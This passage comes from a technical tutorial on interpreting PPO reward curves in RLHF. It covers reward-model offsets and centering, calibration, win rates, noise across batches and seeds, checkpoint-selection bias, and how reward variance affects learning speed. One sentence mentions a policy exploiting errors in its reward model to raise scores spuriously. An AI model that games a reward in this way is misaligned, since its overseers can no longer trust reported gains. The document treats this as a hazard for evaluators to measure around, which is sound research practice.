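| After PPO | 2.87 | 1.33 |

The PPO model's raw score was higher on the girlfriend post (2.87) than on the TV post (1.33). It scored 4.5 points above the human summary on the girlfriend post and level with it on the TV post. Its gains over the supervised model were similar, at 6.3 points on one post and 5.3 on the other.

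The human summaries' scores differ by 3 points between the two posts. Part of this difference may be prompt offset. The human summary of the girlfriend post, a string of clipped phrases separated by semicolons, may also be worse than the other one. The supervised summaries score about the same on both posts, which slightly favors the second explanation, but their quality could differ too, so scores alone can't separate the two explanations.

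### What centering fixes

The usual remedy is to shift the scores so that the human-written summaries have a mean of zero, as Huang and colleagues did. A batch mean score of 1.5 then means that the policy's summaries score, on average, 1.5 points above the mean for human-written summaries.

This reading works because the mean offset is about the same in the batch and the reference set when both contain the same kinds of posts, so subtracting one mean from the other removes it. The single constant can't remove each post's own offset, as the table shows, and it doesn't carry over to a different collection of prompts. If a run adds coding questions halfway through, the curve may jump or drop at that point even if the policy's answers are no better or worse.

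Reward models that differ only in their random seed show how loose the zero is before anyone fixes it. Huang and colleagues trained four at each size and evaluated them on the held-out comparisons. The ± figures are standard deviations across the four seeds:

| | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 2.114 ± 0.939 | 0.925 ± 2.386 | 4.783 ± 1.545 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 1.657 ± 0.086 | 1.361 ± 0.206 | 1.912 ± 0.078 |
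| Accuracy | 62.8 ± 0.2% | 66.9 ± 0.3% | 68.9 ± 0.4% |

At 6.9 billion parameters, reward models trained with different seeds have nearly the same accuracy and a very similar spread of scores, but their mean scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The mean scores of two models picked at random would typically differ by about 2 points on the same summaries.

Huang and colleagues don't state whether they computed these means before or after centering, but before seems much more likely. An average of 4.8 after centering would put ordinary summaries, most of them by fairly weak models, far above the human-written ones. The lowest score on the held-out data also averages only −3.0 across the seeds, whereas the reward model in the two-post table scored the supervised summaries at −3.4 and −4.0. Lowering the held-out scores by about 4.8 would make the two sets of numbers consistent.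 If so, the ±1.5 describes uncentered reward models, and centering would remove most of it, and by construction all of it on the reference summaries.

Mean scores from two runs can be compared directly if the runs use the same reward model, the same prompts and no rescaling. If the reward model is the same but the prompts differ, it makes more sense to compare each run's gain over a common baseline, such as the starting policy's responses to that run's prompts. If the reward models differ, the heights of the two curves are not comparable unless both are centered on the same references, and even then a one-point difference may not mean the same thing on both scales. It is safer to score the final responses from both runs with one reward model, though the comparison favors a policy that was trained against that model.

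### What one point is worth

The Bradley-Terry formula gives the vertical axis a unit. If one response scores one point higher than another on the same prompt, the predicted probability that it is preferred is 73 percent, regardless of where the zero is.

This no longer holds if the scores have been rescaled, as when Ziegler and colleagues set the variance to 1. If the raw scores had a standard deviation $\sigma_r$ of 1.9, like those of the largest reward models above, one normalized point equals 1.9 raw points and corresponds to a predicted preference of 87 percent. Making this conversion requires a record of $\sigma_r$.

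The reward model also has to be calibrated, which means that when two responses' scores differ by one point, labelers choose the higher-scoring one 73 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues checked this by plotting accuracy against the score gap on held-out comparisons. Accuracy rose with the gap, but the reward models were "under-calibrated", probably because the held-out summaries came from a varied set of models.

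A plot of labeler agreement against score gap can be used to roughly correct the scores. Suppose labelers agree with the reward model in only 65 percent of comparisons with a one-point gap. The sigmoid reaches 65 percent at 0.62, so each point is worth about 0.62. If the same factor applies throughout, a two-point gain predicts that labelers will prefer the higher-scoring response 78 percent of the time instead of 88. The correction comes from comparisons between older responses, so it may not hold for text that PPO produces later.

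### Averages and win rates

It is tempting to take a reward curve that has risen by one point, apply the sigmoid, and announce a predicted win rate of 73 percent. This is wrong even for a perfectly calibrated reward model. If $\Delta_i$ is the score gap between the new and old responses to prompt $i$, the predicted win rate over $N$ prompts is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(\Delta_i), \qquad \text{which generally differs from} \qquad \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta_i\Big).$$

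The sigmoid flattens out at both ends. A response that already wins 99 percent of comparisons has almost nothing to gain from another five points, but those five points count in full toward the mean score. All three of these cases have a mean gain of exactly 1.0:

| Change in score | Sigmoid of the mean gain | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt gains 1 | 73% | 73% |
| One prompt in ten gains 10, the rest gain 0 | 73% | 55% |
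| One prompt in four gains 7, the rest lose 1 | 73% | 45% |

In the last case, the curve rises by one point even though the reward model predicts that labelers would prefer the old responses more often. Such extreme cases are probably rare, but milder ones should be common because the gain always varies across prompts. If the gaps between new and old scores are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the predicted win rate is about 65 percent.

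Calculating the new policy's predicted win rate over the old one requires individual scores. The batch means in a training log aren't enough, and they come from different prompts at each step. Instead, one samples a response from each policy to every prompt in a fixed set, scores both responses, applies the sigmoid to each gap in score, and averages the results. The average is still the reward model's prediction, which can be tested only by comparing it with actual judgments.

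### A higher mean because responses finish

Some increases in the mean score have little to do with what the responses contain. Suppose finished responses average 2.0, and the code gives every response without an EOS token a score of −1. If 20 percent of responses are unfinished, the batch mean score is

$$0.8 \times 2.0 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 1.4.$$

Now the policy learns to stop in time, and the newly finished responses score 2.0 like the rest. The mean rises by 0.6 points to 2.0, although the responses that were already finishing are no better than before.

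Some of this gain reflects a real improvement, since most people prefer a complete summary to one that breaks off mid-sentence. But its size depends on the constant −1, which no labeler chose. With the −10 that Ivison and colleagues give as an example, the mean would start at −0.4 and rise by 2.4 points for the same change in behavior. The mean can also fall when the policy learns to finish. If finished responses average −2.0, as they might early in training, it drops from −1.8 to −2.0.

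TRL's *val/num_eos_tokens* counts EOS tokens, which roughly indicates how many responses are complete. If the count and the score rise together and level off at the same time, the score probably rose because more responses were finishing. A more direct check is to plot the share of unfinished responses and the mean score of finished ones separately. That mean can fall as more responses finish, even if none get worse. For example, if finished responses average 2.0 and are joined by new ones that score 1.0 and make up a fifth of the enlarged group, the mean drops to 1.8.

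### When normalization flattens a real gain

Normalizing the scores once shifts or rescales the axis without changing the curve's shape. Running normalization does change the shape, because it keeps updating the mean and standard deviation during training. An older version of Hugging Face's PPO trainer imports a `RunningMoments` class to track these statistics.

Imagine a run in which the raw mean score rises steadily from 0 to 3 over 1,500 steps, while scores within each batch have a standard deviation of 1.5. What the plot shows depends on how the program normalizes:

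- If it subtracts each batch's own mean, the curve is exactly zero at every step.
- If it subtracts a moving average that lags about 100 steps behind, the gap settles at 0.2 raw points, because the score rises by 0.002 per step. After a short initial climb, the curve is flat.
- If it uses the mean and standard deviation of all scores so far, the running mean at the end is 1.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.73. The last batch appears at $(3 - 1.5)/1.73 = 0.87$.

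The policy and its responses are the same in all three cases. With either running average, the plot becomes even more misleading once the raw score levels off at 3. The running mean keeps rising toward 3, so the normalized curve falls back toward zero and the policy appears to be getting worse when its raw score is steady. Programs that normalize scores this way should therefore log the raw mean as a separate curve before normalizing.

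## How batch noise hides or imitates improvement

A reward curve stays jagged even when the policy stops changing, because each batch has different prompts and newly sampled responses. In *Practical Exercise*, a thread on a Hugging Face forum, a learner running GRPO expected the reward to settle after 150 to 200 steps and asked whether it was normal that it hadn't. This is normal. Longer training doesn't by itself make a batch's mean reward less noisy, because the noise depends on how many prompts and responses the batch contains and how widely their scores vary.

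### Noise from prompts and noise from responses

Take a batch with $P$ prompts and $k$ responses to each. Every prompt has an expected score, the average that the policy would reach over endless attempts at that prompt. Write $\sigma_b^2$ for the variance of these expected scores between prompts, and $\sigma_w^2$ for the average variance among responses to the same prompt. If the program draws its prompts at random, the variance of the batch mean score is

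$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Pk}.$$

Between-prompt variance arises because some Reddit posts are easier to summarize well than others, and because the reward model's scores may have a different offset for each prompt. Within-prompt variance comes from sampling, since the policy may summarize the same post well on one attempt and badly on the next. A higher temperature usually widens this spread.

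Suppose that $\sigma_b$ is 1.5, $\sigma_w$ is 1.0, and the policy writes one response per prompt. These values are invented, but they give individual scores a standard deviation of 1.8, close to the 1.9 that Huang and colleagues measured for their largest reward models. The standard error of a batch mean, which is the typical size of its random error, is then $\sqrt{3.25/64} = 0.23$ for 64 prompts and 0.08 for 512.

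Extra responses to the same prompts help much less than extra prompts, because they can't average out luck in which prompts came up:

| Prompts × responses per prompt | Total responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 1 | 64 | 0.23 |
| 64 × 8 | 512 | 0.19 |
| 32 × 16 | 512 | 0.27 |
| 512 × 1 | 512 | 0.08 |

DeepSeek-R1's GRPO training sampled 16 responses to each of 32 prompts per step. With the variances assumed here, its reward curve would be more than three times as noisy as one from 512 separate prompts, even though each point averages 512 scores in both cases.

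The same split applies to the policy's updates. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) prove that for a fixed number of responses and a fixed baseline, the gradient is least noisy with one response per prompt. They also measured this noise on a 7-billion-parameter model with program-checked rewards. Eight responses to each prompt consistently gave a noisier gradient than one response to each of eight times as many prompts, and the gap was wider when the prompts covered several domains. GRPO can't avoid some of this noise because it needs several responses per prompt, whereas PPO can use a different prompt for every response.

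Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise and gives an example with true/false questions. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. With ordinary sampling, the between-question variance is 1/12 and the within-question variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so each question scores either 0 or 1 every time. The within-question variance disappears, but the between-question variance rises to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and averaging several answers per question no longer reduces it. In a PPO run, a lower temperature also changes the policy whose score is plotted.

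### Fitting a line through the batches

Suppose the policy's true mean score rises by 0.3 over 100 steps, with 64 prompts per step. Each batch mean has a standard error of 0.23, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of $0.23 \times \sqrt{2} = 0.32$, which is larger than the gain. The last batch would score below the first about 17 percent of the time, so comparing only the two ends of the curve is an unreliable way to detect the improvement.

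A straight line fitted through all 100 batch means is far more sensitive. If each batch mean has a standard error of $\sigma_{\text{batch}}$, the fitted rise over $n$ steps has a standard error of about

$$\sigma_{\text{batch}} \sqrt{12/n}.$$

For 100 steps this comes to $0.23 \times 0.35 = 0.08$. The true gain of 0.3 is then nearly four standard errors, which chance alone would very rarely produce. The table shows the size of the same gain, in standard errors, at three batch sizes:

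| Prompts per batch | Comparing two batches | Line through 100 batches |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| 512 | 2.7 | 10.9 |

The calculation assumes that the true mean follows a roughly straight line and that batch errors are independent of each other. A few ordinary features of training violate the independence assumption.

Huang and colleagues use every post once before they reshuffle, so a batch of easy posts leaves slightly harder ones for the rest of the pass. This makes the fitted line a little more precise than the formula implies. With 512 prompts per step, a pass through their 116,722 posts takes about 228 steps. Any two complete passes contain the same posts, so comparing their average scores removes the noise from the choice of prompts.

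If the dataset isn't shuffled, neighboring batches resemble each other and the standard error is too small. Chance results in one batch can also affect the score long afterward, because each update depends partly on which responses happened to score well and the next update starts from the resulting policy. One check is to plot each batch mean's distance from the fitted line. If the points stay on one side of the line for dozens of steps at a time, their errors aren't independent or the trend isn't straight.

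### How a flat policy can produce a rising curve

The simplest cause is a change in the prompts. Suppose posts about relationships score 2 points higher than other posts on average, and their share of the batch grows from 30 to 45 percent as training moves through an ordered dataset. The batch mean score rises by 0.3 points with no change in the policy. A curriculum that moves from easy prompts to hard ones lowers the mean score, which can keep the curve flat while the policy improves. Shuffling prevents a lasting shift in the mix, although individual batches can still be easy by chance. With 64 prompts, roughly one batch in 40 has a mean at least 0.45 points too high.

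Smoothing is harder to spot as a cause because it does reduce noise. Exponential smoothing replaces each batch mean $x_t$ with a running average,

$$m_t = w\,m_{t-1} + (1-w)\,x_t,$$

where the weight $w$ sets how much of the old average survives each step. With independent errors, the standard deviation of the noise eventually falls to $\sqrt{(1-w)/(1+w)}$ of its original size. At $w = 0.9$ this is 23 percent, which reduces the noise in the 64-prompt example from 0.23 to about 0.05.

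Neighboring points on the smoothed curve share most of their data. Their errors have a correlation of 0.9, which falls only to 0.35 for points ten steps apart. Noise that is easy to recognize as jitter in the raw curve becomes slow waves that look like periods of learning and forgetting. A stretch of 100 smoothed points estimates the average level about as precisely as five independent points with the same spread. Any fitted line or standard error should therefore use the raw batch means.

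The start of a smoothed curve is especially easy to misread. If the smoothing starts from the first batch mean and that mean happens to be 0.45 points too low, the average is still about 0.16 points too low after ten steps and 0.05 after twenty. A policy that isn't improving then appears to gain 0.4 points in twenty steps, at the stage of training when people expect the fastest learning.

Picking the best checkpoint also adds bias. If someone scores 20 equally good saved copies of the policy on 64 new prompts each and keeps the one with the highest mean, it will look about 0.42 points better than it is, on average. This is more than the gain in the example above. The bias arises because the largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 1.9 standard errors. With 100 checkpoints, it grows to 2.5 standard errors. It shrinks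 if some checkpoints really are better, because luck then has less influence on which one is picked.

Scoring the winner again on new prompts removes the bias. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) describes a search in which a language model writes reinforcement learning algorithms and the highest-scoring one is selected. On re-evaluation, the selected algorithms scored lower than they had at selection on 7 of 9 tasks, by up to 0.071. These candidates were algorithms rather than checkpoints, but picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the winner's quality in both cases.

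Small evaluation sets make the problem much worse. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes choosing a search-agent checkpoint that answered 66.7 percent of about 36 trivia questions correctly. On 500 questions, it answered 55.6 percent correctly. With 36 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval around an accuracy near one-half extends about 16 percentage points in each direction, so the ranking of similar checkpoints is mostly luck.

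A gap between the best checkpoint and the final one can also reflect a real decline. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, used GRPO to train several models to write short Python programs, with unit tests as the reward. Without added noise in the reward, Qwen3 8B reached a best validation reward of 0.900 and finished at 0.884, a gap that could largely come from picking the highest of several noisy scores. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.658 to 0.505. Its final score varied by only 0.025 between its two runs, so most of the fall was probably a real decline late in training. Plesner and colleagues also compared models at fixed training steps, to avoid favoring runs with more checkpoints.

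### How a real gain can stay hidden

Small batches are the most common reason that noise hides a real improvement. With 8 prompts per step, the example's gain of 0.3 over 100 steps is only 1.4 standard errors, even with a fitted line. If the same gain took 800 steps, it would be as clear as with 64 prompts over 100 steps, because the precision of the trend depends on the total number of responses. Small batches can also impair learning. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), downstream benchmark scores stopped improving early in runs with smaller batches, even as scores on held-out problems similar to the training problems continued to rise.

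A few extreme scores can add more noise than all the others combined. Suppose that in batches of 64, finished responses average 2.0 and the 5 percent that are truncated get the −10 that Ivison and colleagues assign. Each truncated response lowers the batch mean by 12/64, or 0.19 points, and a typical batch contains one to five of them. If finished responses have the same spread as before, the standard error of the batch mean rises from 0.23 to 0.39. A gain of 0.3 among finished responses over 100 steps is then only about 2.1 times the standard error of the estimated gain, down from 3.8.

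One response to heavy tails is to plot the *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of the scores, next to the ordinary mean. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommend it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) for summarizing results across games, where a few outliers can dominate an average. It would make the curve in this example much steadier because it drops the truncated responses. But dropping them would also hide the improvement if the policy learned to finish its responses more often, so the interquartile mean can't replace the ordinary mean.

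Gains on some prompts can also cancel losses on others. If half the prompts gain 0.6 points and the other half lose 0.6, the true mean doesn't move, so a larger batch won't reveal the change. Comparing scores prompt by prompt may not reveal it either, because with one response from each checkpoint, the noise in a single prompt's difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 1.0 = 1.4$, more than twice the change. Detecting the change requires either many responses per prompt or averages over sensible groups of prompts, such as those from each subreddit.

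### Run-to-run variation

The noise discussed so far comes from measuring a single run. Training again with another random seed produces a different policy, and perhaps a different final score. In *WinDOM* (2026), which used GRPO in TRL to train a model to locate items on a computer screen, the seed determined which 8,000 prompts the run used, their order, and the random sampling of responses. All runs started from the same checkpoint. Adding evaluation prompts measures one run's result more precisely, but it doesn't show what a second run would have scored.

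Variation between random seeds makes it easy to present luck as progress. If someone trains five policies with the same settings but different seeds and shows only the best curve, its final score will on average be 1.2 standard deviations above the mean across seeds. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several well-known codebases included code to search for the best random seed.

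In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test gave a p-value of 0.0016, which is probably too small because the test appears to cover whole training curves, whose neighboring points aren't independent. Even so, the averages differed enough to show that five runs per method could mislead.

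Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs to see what a typical paper would have reported. Most papers had used three to five runs, but the median score across games varied so much between draws that a reliable comparison needed about 50 to 100. One published ranking of two algorithms may have been wrong. They also found that some papers reported the highest score during training while others reported the final score. For some algorithms, the gap between these two scores was larger than the claimed improvement.

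Measurements on language models are more mixed. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) has the closest to PPO. It trained a model on math problems three times with GRPO and three times with VC-PPO, a PPO variant. Average accuracy over six benchmarks ranged from 49.5 to 50.2 percent for GRPO and from 50.4 to 51.2 percent for VC-PPO. Scores on single benchmarks varied more, by 2.3 points on the AIME 2024 competition for both algorithms. In *WinDOM*, the three GRPO runs differed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which used reinforcement learning on coding problems, reports a standard deviation across seeds of 0.7 to 1.0 points with 7 billion parameters and below 0.5 points with 32 billion.

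Other experiments were much less stable. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek. They built five more training datasets to improve its accuracy before testing the effect of the seed. Three runs of one configuration scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had been trying to interpret. This was supervised fine-tuning, which *SD-Search* (2026) describes as generally steadier across seeds than reinforcement learning.

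Changing the seed can even reverse the direction of an effect. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a measure of how much a model's behavior depended on its reasoning was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 in three reinforcement learning runs with the same accuracy reward. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) considered improvements of the size that other papers report and found that, if runs varied as much as those of its own computer-use agents, a single run would show the wrong sign almost as often as the right one.

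None of these experiments measured the score of a learned reward model under ordinary PPO, so we can't use them to estimate a standard seed variance for a reward curve. Huang and colleagues repeated their PPO experiments with four seeds, but they also trained their reward models with four seeds. If each PPO run used the reward model with the matching seed, differences between the reward curves also reflect differences between the reward models. Isolating the variation due to PPO would require using the same reward model and starting policy in every run.

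The number of runs needed follows from a standard power calculation, which *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) introduced to many reinforcement learning researchers. To detect a true difference $\Delta$ between two methods in 80 percent of experiments, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each method needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs, where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of the final result across seeds. Verma, whose runs mostly used GRPO, measured about 5 percentage points and calculates that a 5-point difference needs 16 runs per method, a 3-point difference 44, and a 2-point difference nearly a hundred. If the standard deviation were 1 point, as in the less stable 7-billion-parameter coding runs, four runs would be enough for a 2-point difference. It is therefore worth measuring the seed variance before deciding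 how many runs to pay for.

A few runs give only a rough estimate of that variance. In *CRAX* (2026), a set of reinforcement learning benchmarks outside language modeling, the 95 percent interval was about ±90 percent of the mean with two seeds, ±40 percent with three and ±22 percent with five. The average can be especially misleading when runs either succeed or fail. *RLDISCOVER* reports that one algorithm scored −178.6 over three seeds, two of which failed, and −144.9 over ten, eight of which succeeded.

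### Scoring the same prompts at every checkpoint

The best way to deal with batch noise is to test every saved checkpoint on the same set of prompts, which the policy never trains on, using the same reward model, sampling temperature and length limit. The gain on each prompt is the later checkpoint's score minus the earlier one's, and the overall gain is the average across prompts.

This cancels anything that a prompt contributes equally to both scores, including its general difficulty and its offset. For $N$ prompts with $k$ responses from each checkpoint, the standard error of the average gain is

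$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_d^2 + 2\sigma_w^2/k}{N}},$$

where $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the true gain from prompt to prompt. If the policy improves equally on every prompt, $\sigma_d$ is zero, and the example gives these standard errors:

| Comparison of two checkpoints | 64 prompts | 512 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts, one response each | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Same prompts, one response each | 0.18 | 0.06 |
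| Same prompts, four responses each | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Using the same prompts for both measurements lowers the standard error by 45 percent, which would otherwise take 3.25 times as many prompts. At 64 prompts, a gain of 0.3 is 0.9 standard errors with different prompts, 1.7 with the same prompts, and 3.4 with the same prompts and four responses to each. One response to each of 256 prompts would take the same amount of generation as this last option and be at least as precise. It would be more precise if the gain varied between prompts, because extra responses to the same prompts don't reduce that variation.

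A curve on fixed prompts can look steadier than the evidence justifies. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that such a curve shows the noise from generating answers but none of the uncertainty from the choice of questions, since the questions never change. Another equally good set might have produced a smaller gain. To include this uncertainty, one can *bootstrap* over prompts:

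1. Calculate the average gain for each prompt.
2. Draw $N$ prompts at random from the evaluation set, allowing repeats, and average their gains.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the averages.

If that range excludes zero, the rise in score probably extends to other prompts of the same kind. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple mean, where the standard error can be calculated as the standard deviation of the per-prompt gains divided by $\sqrt{N}$. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities whose standard error has no convenient formula, such as the interquartile mean.

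Resampling has to keep all responses to one prompt together, because they aren't independent. The same goes for closely related prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases for this reason. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument* also runs its comparison on two sets of answers from the same model, where the true difference is zero. A PPO user could do the same with one checkpoint. If the comparison often shows a gain, something is wrong with the sampling or the statistics.

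Wang's reanalysis of two training runs shows how much the measured difference between them depends on the method of analysis. Both runs started from the same checkpoint, and run B had higher accuracy than run A throughout on 500 software-repair tasks. The difference was not meaningful in an analysis that ignored which tasks the runs shared. Comparing the runs task by task gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5. The averaging needed no new responses, but the result describes the policy over a stretch of training instead of at one step.

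Testing many checkpoints makes it more likely that at least one will look better by chance. If 20 checkpoints are no better than the starting policy and each comparison has a 5 percent chance of wrongly showing an improvement, the chance of at least one such error is 64 percent when the comparisons are independent. They aren't fully independent here because all 20 share the starting policy and the prompts, but the risk is still well above 5 percent. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, finds that claims about the ranking of several models need both question-by-question comparison and a correction for the number of comparisons. For a PPO run, the simplest solution is to choose in advance which checkpoint to test, such as the last one.

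The bootstrap over prompts can show that one run's policy raised its score, but a claim about a training method also needs several seeds. Suppose the final score varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2. With three independent runs per method, the difference between two methods has a standard error of $0.2 \times \sqrt{2/3} = 0.16$, however many prompts each policy answers, so a difference of 0.3 is weak evidence. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) notes that most tests in its GRPO experiments "compare specific checkpoints, not seed distributions". For the main configurations, the researchers trained a second seed and compared the methods within each seed. The overall results shifted between seeds, but their method was ahead both times, by 1.0 and 0.7 points.

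Using more prompts and more seeds can show that the score has risen, but not whether the responses are better, because the same reward model scores all of them. If the policy has learned to exploit an error in the reward model, a larger evaluation only measures the spurious gain more precisely.

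## Why some reward models produce steep curves and others flat ones

Two PPO runs with the same starting policy, prompts and settings can have very different reward curves, one steep and the other nearly flat, if they use different reward models. Much of the difference comes from how much each reward model's scores vary across responses that the policy already writes.

### The gradient as a covariance

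For one prompt $x$, the gradient of the expected score with respect to the policy's weights $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

The probabilities of all responses sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$ averages to zero over the policy's responses. When one factor of a product averages to zero, the expected product is a covariance:

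$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \text{Cov}_{y \sim \pi}\big(r(x,y),\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to change the weights to make response $y$ more likely. If every sampled response gets the same score, whether 2.0 or −5, the covariance is zero and the scores give the policy no direction to move in. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the gradient shrinks as the scores get closer together. The KL penalty gives no direction at the start either, because its gradient is zero while the policy equals the reference model.

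The covariance weights each response by its probability. If a reward model scores an excellent summary ten points above the rest, but the policy generates that summary only once in a million attempts, the high score hardly affects the gradient.

Suppose the policy can write only three summaries of a post, and training adjusts a separate logit for each. Two reward models rank the summaries identically, so they are equally accurate, but one spreads its scores ten times as widely. The gradient for each logit is the summary's probability times its score minus the mean score (p × (score − mean)).

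| | Vague | Decent | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Wide model: score | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Wide model: gradient | −0.60 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Wide model: probability after one step | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Narrow model: score | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Narrow model: gradient | −0.060 | 0.024 | 0.036 |
| Narrow model: probability after one step | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

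The step adds each gradient to its logit. The mean score then rises by 0.52 points with the wide model and by 0.005 with the narrow one, so the narrow curve is about a hundred times flatter. A factor of about ten comes from slower learning. The other factor of ten comes from the scale, because the same change in the policy raises the score by a tenth as many points with the narrow model.

### What whitening repairs

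Whitening the advantages removes the difference in learning speed in this example. With an exact baseline, the three summaries get whitened advantages of −0.96, 0.64 and 1.44 under both reward models, so the policy makes the same update. The plotted curves still differ tenfold, but only because the two models score on different scales.

Whitening uses one standard deviation for the whole batch, so it can't even out differences in score spread between prompts. Suppose a single reward model gives the wide scores on relationship posts and the narrow scores on posts about parents, with half the batch from each. After whitening, the excellent summary has an advantage of 2.03 on a relationship post and 0.20 on a post about parents. The policy learns mainly from the relationship posts, and a rising curve shows little about its progress on the others.

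GRPO's scaling within each prompt's group would remove this imbalance. But if all the responses to a prompt are equally good and their scores differ by a hundredth of a point by chance, GRPO also scales those differences up to the size of real differences in quality.

Whitening also magnifies noise. Suppose the value model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. After whitening, the real differences between summaries have a standard deviation of 0.93 with the wide model but only 0.24 with the narrow one, so the narrow model's updates come mostly from error. Whitening also doesn't change the balance between the score and the KL penalty, because PPO combines them before it whitens the advantages. At the same $\beta$, the penalty weighs ten times as much relative to the narrow model's scores as it does relative to the wide model's.

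### Perfect accuracy and slow learning

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) turn the covariance argument into theorems. They compare a reward model's *accuracy*, the share of response pairs it ranks in the same order as the true reward, regardless of how far apart the scores are, with its *reward variance*, the variance of its scores among one policy's responses to the same prompt.

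Their first theorem gives a minimum training time. For the expected reward on a prompt to rise by a fixed amount, training needs a time at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises the minimum tenfold. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the score. Razin and colleagues prove it by showing that the higher derivatives shrink along with the gradient. Otherwise, a gradient that started small could grow quickly once training began.

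The other main theorem is that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly, and another that misranks almost every pair of responses but raises it fast. The slow one ranks all the likely responses correctly but gives them almost equal scores. The fast one scores a single good response far above everything else. The proof assumes exact gradients, tiny steps and a separate adjustable number for every possible response. It establishes that accuracy can't guarantee speed, but not how often accurate reward models are slow in practice.

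To test this, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and then trained it with RLOO, not PPO. A strong public reward model, ArmoRM, served as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences. The share of comparisons drawn from the policy's own responses ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' responses. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores compressed but their order unchanged. They put all the rewards on a common scale before measuring variance.

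| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed gold reward raised the gold reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, even training on the gold reward directly was slower than training on one of its imperfect copies, though with longer training the copies' gains leveled off sooner and sometimes reversed. These are the Pearson correlations with the gains after one epoch:

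| Property of the reward model | Gain in its own score | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on policy's responses | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The correlations don't show that accuracy does harm. They rest on a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be perfectly accurate and slow, and they note that the relationship can look different with another selection. Policies trained with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold reward with less KL divergence. The five trained reward models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own responses, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. The evidence that variance matters on its own comes from the squeezed and unsqueezed gold rewards.

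PPO may not slow down by the same amount. Standard RLOO doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation, so compressing the scores directly slows training. Advantage whitening includes that division and would probably restore some of the lost speed.

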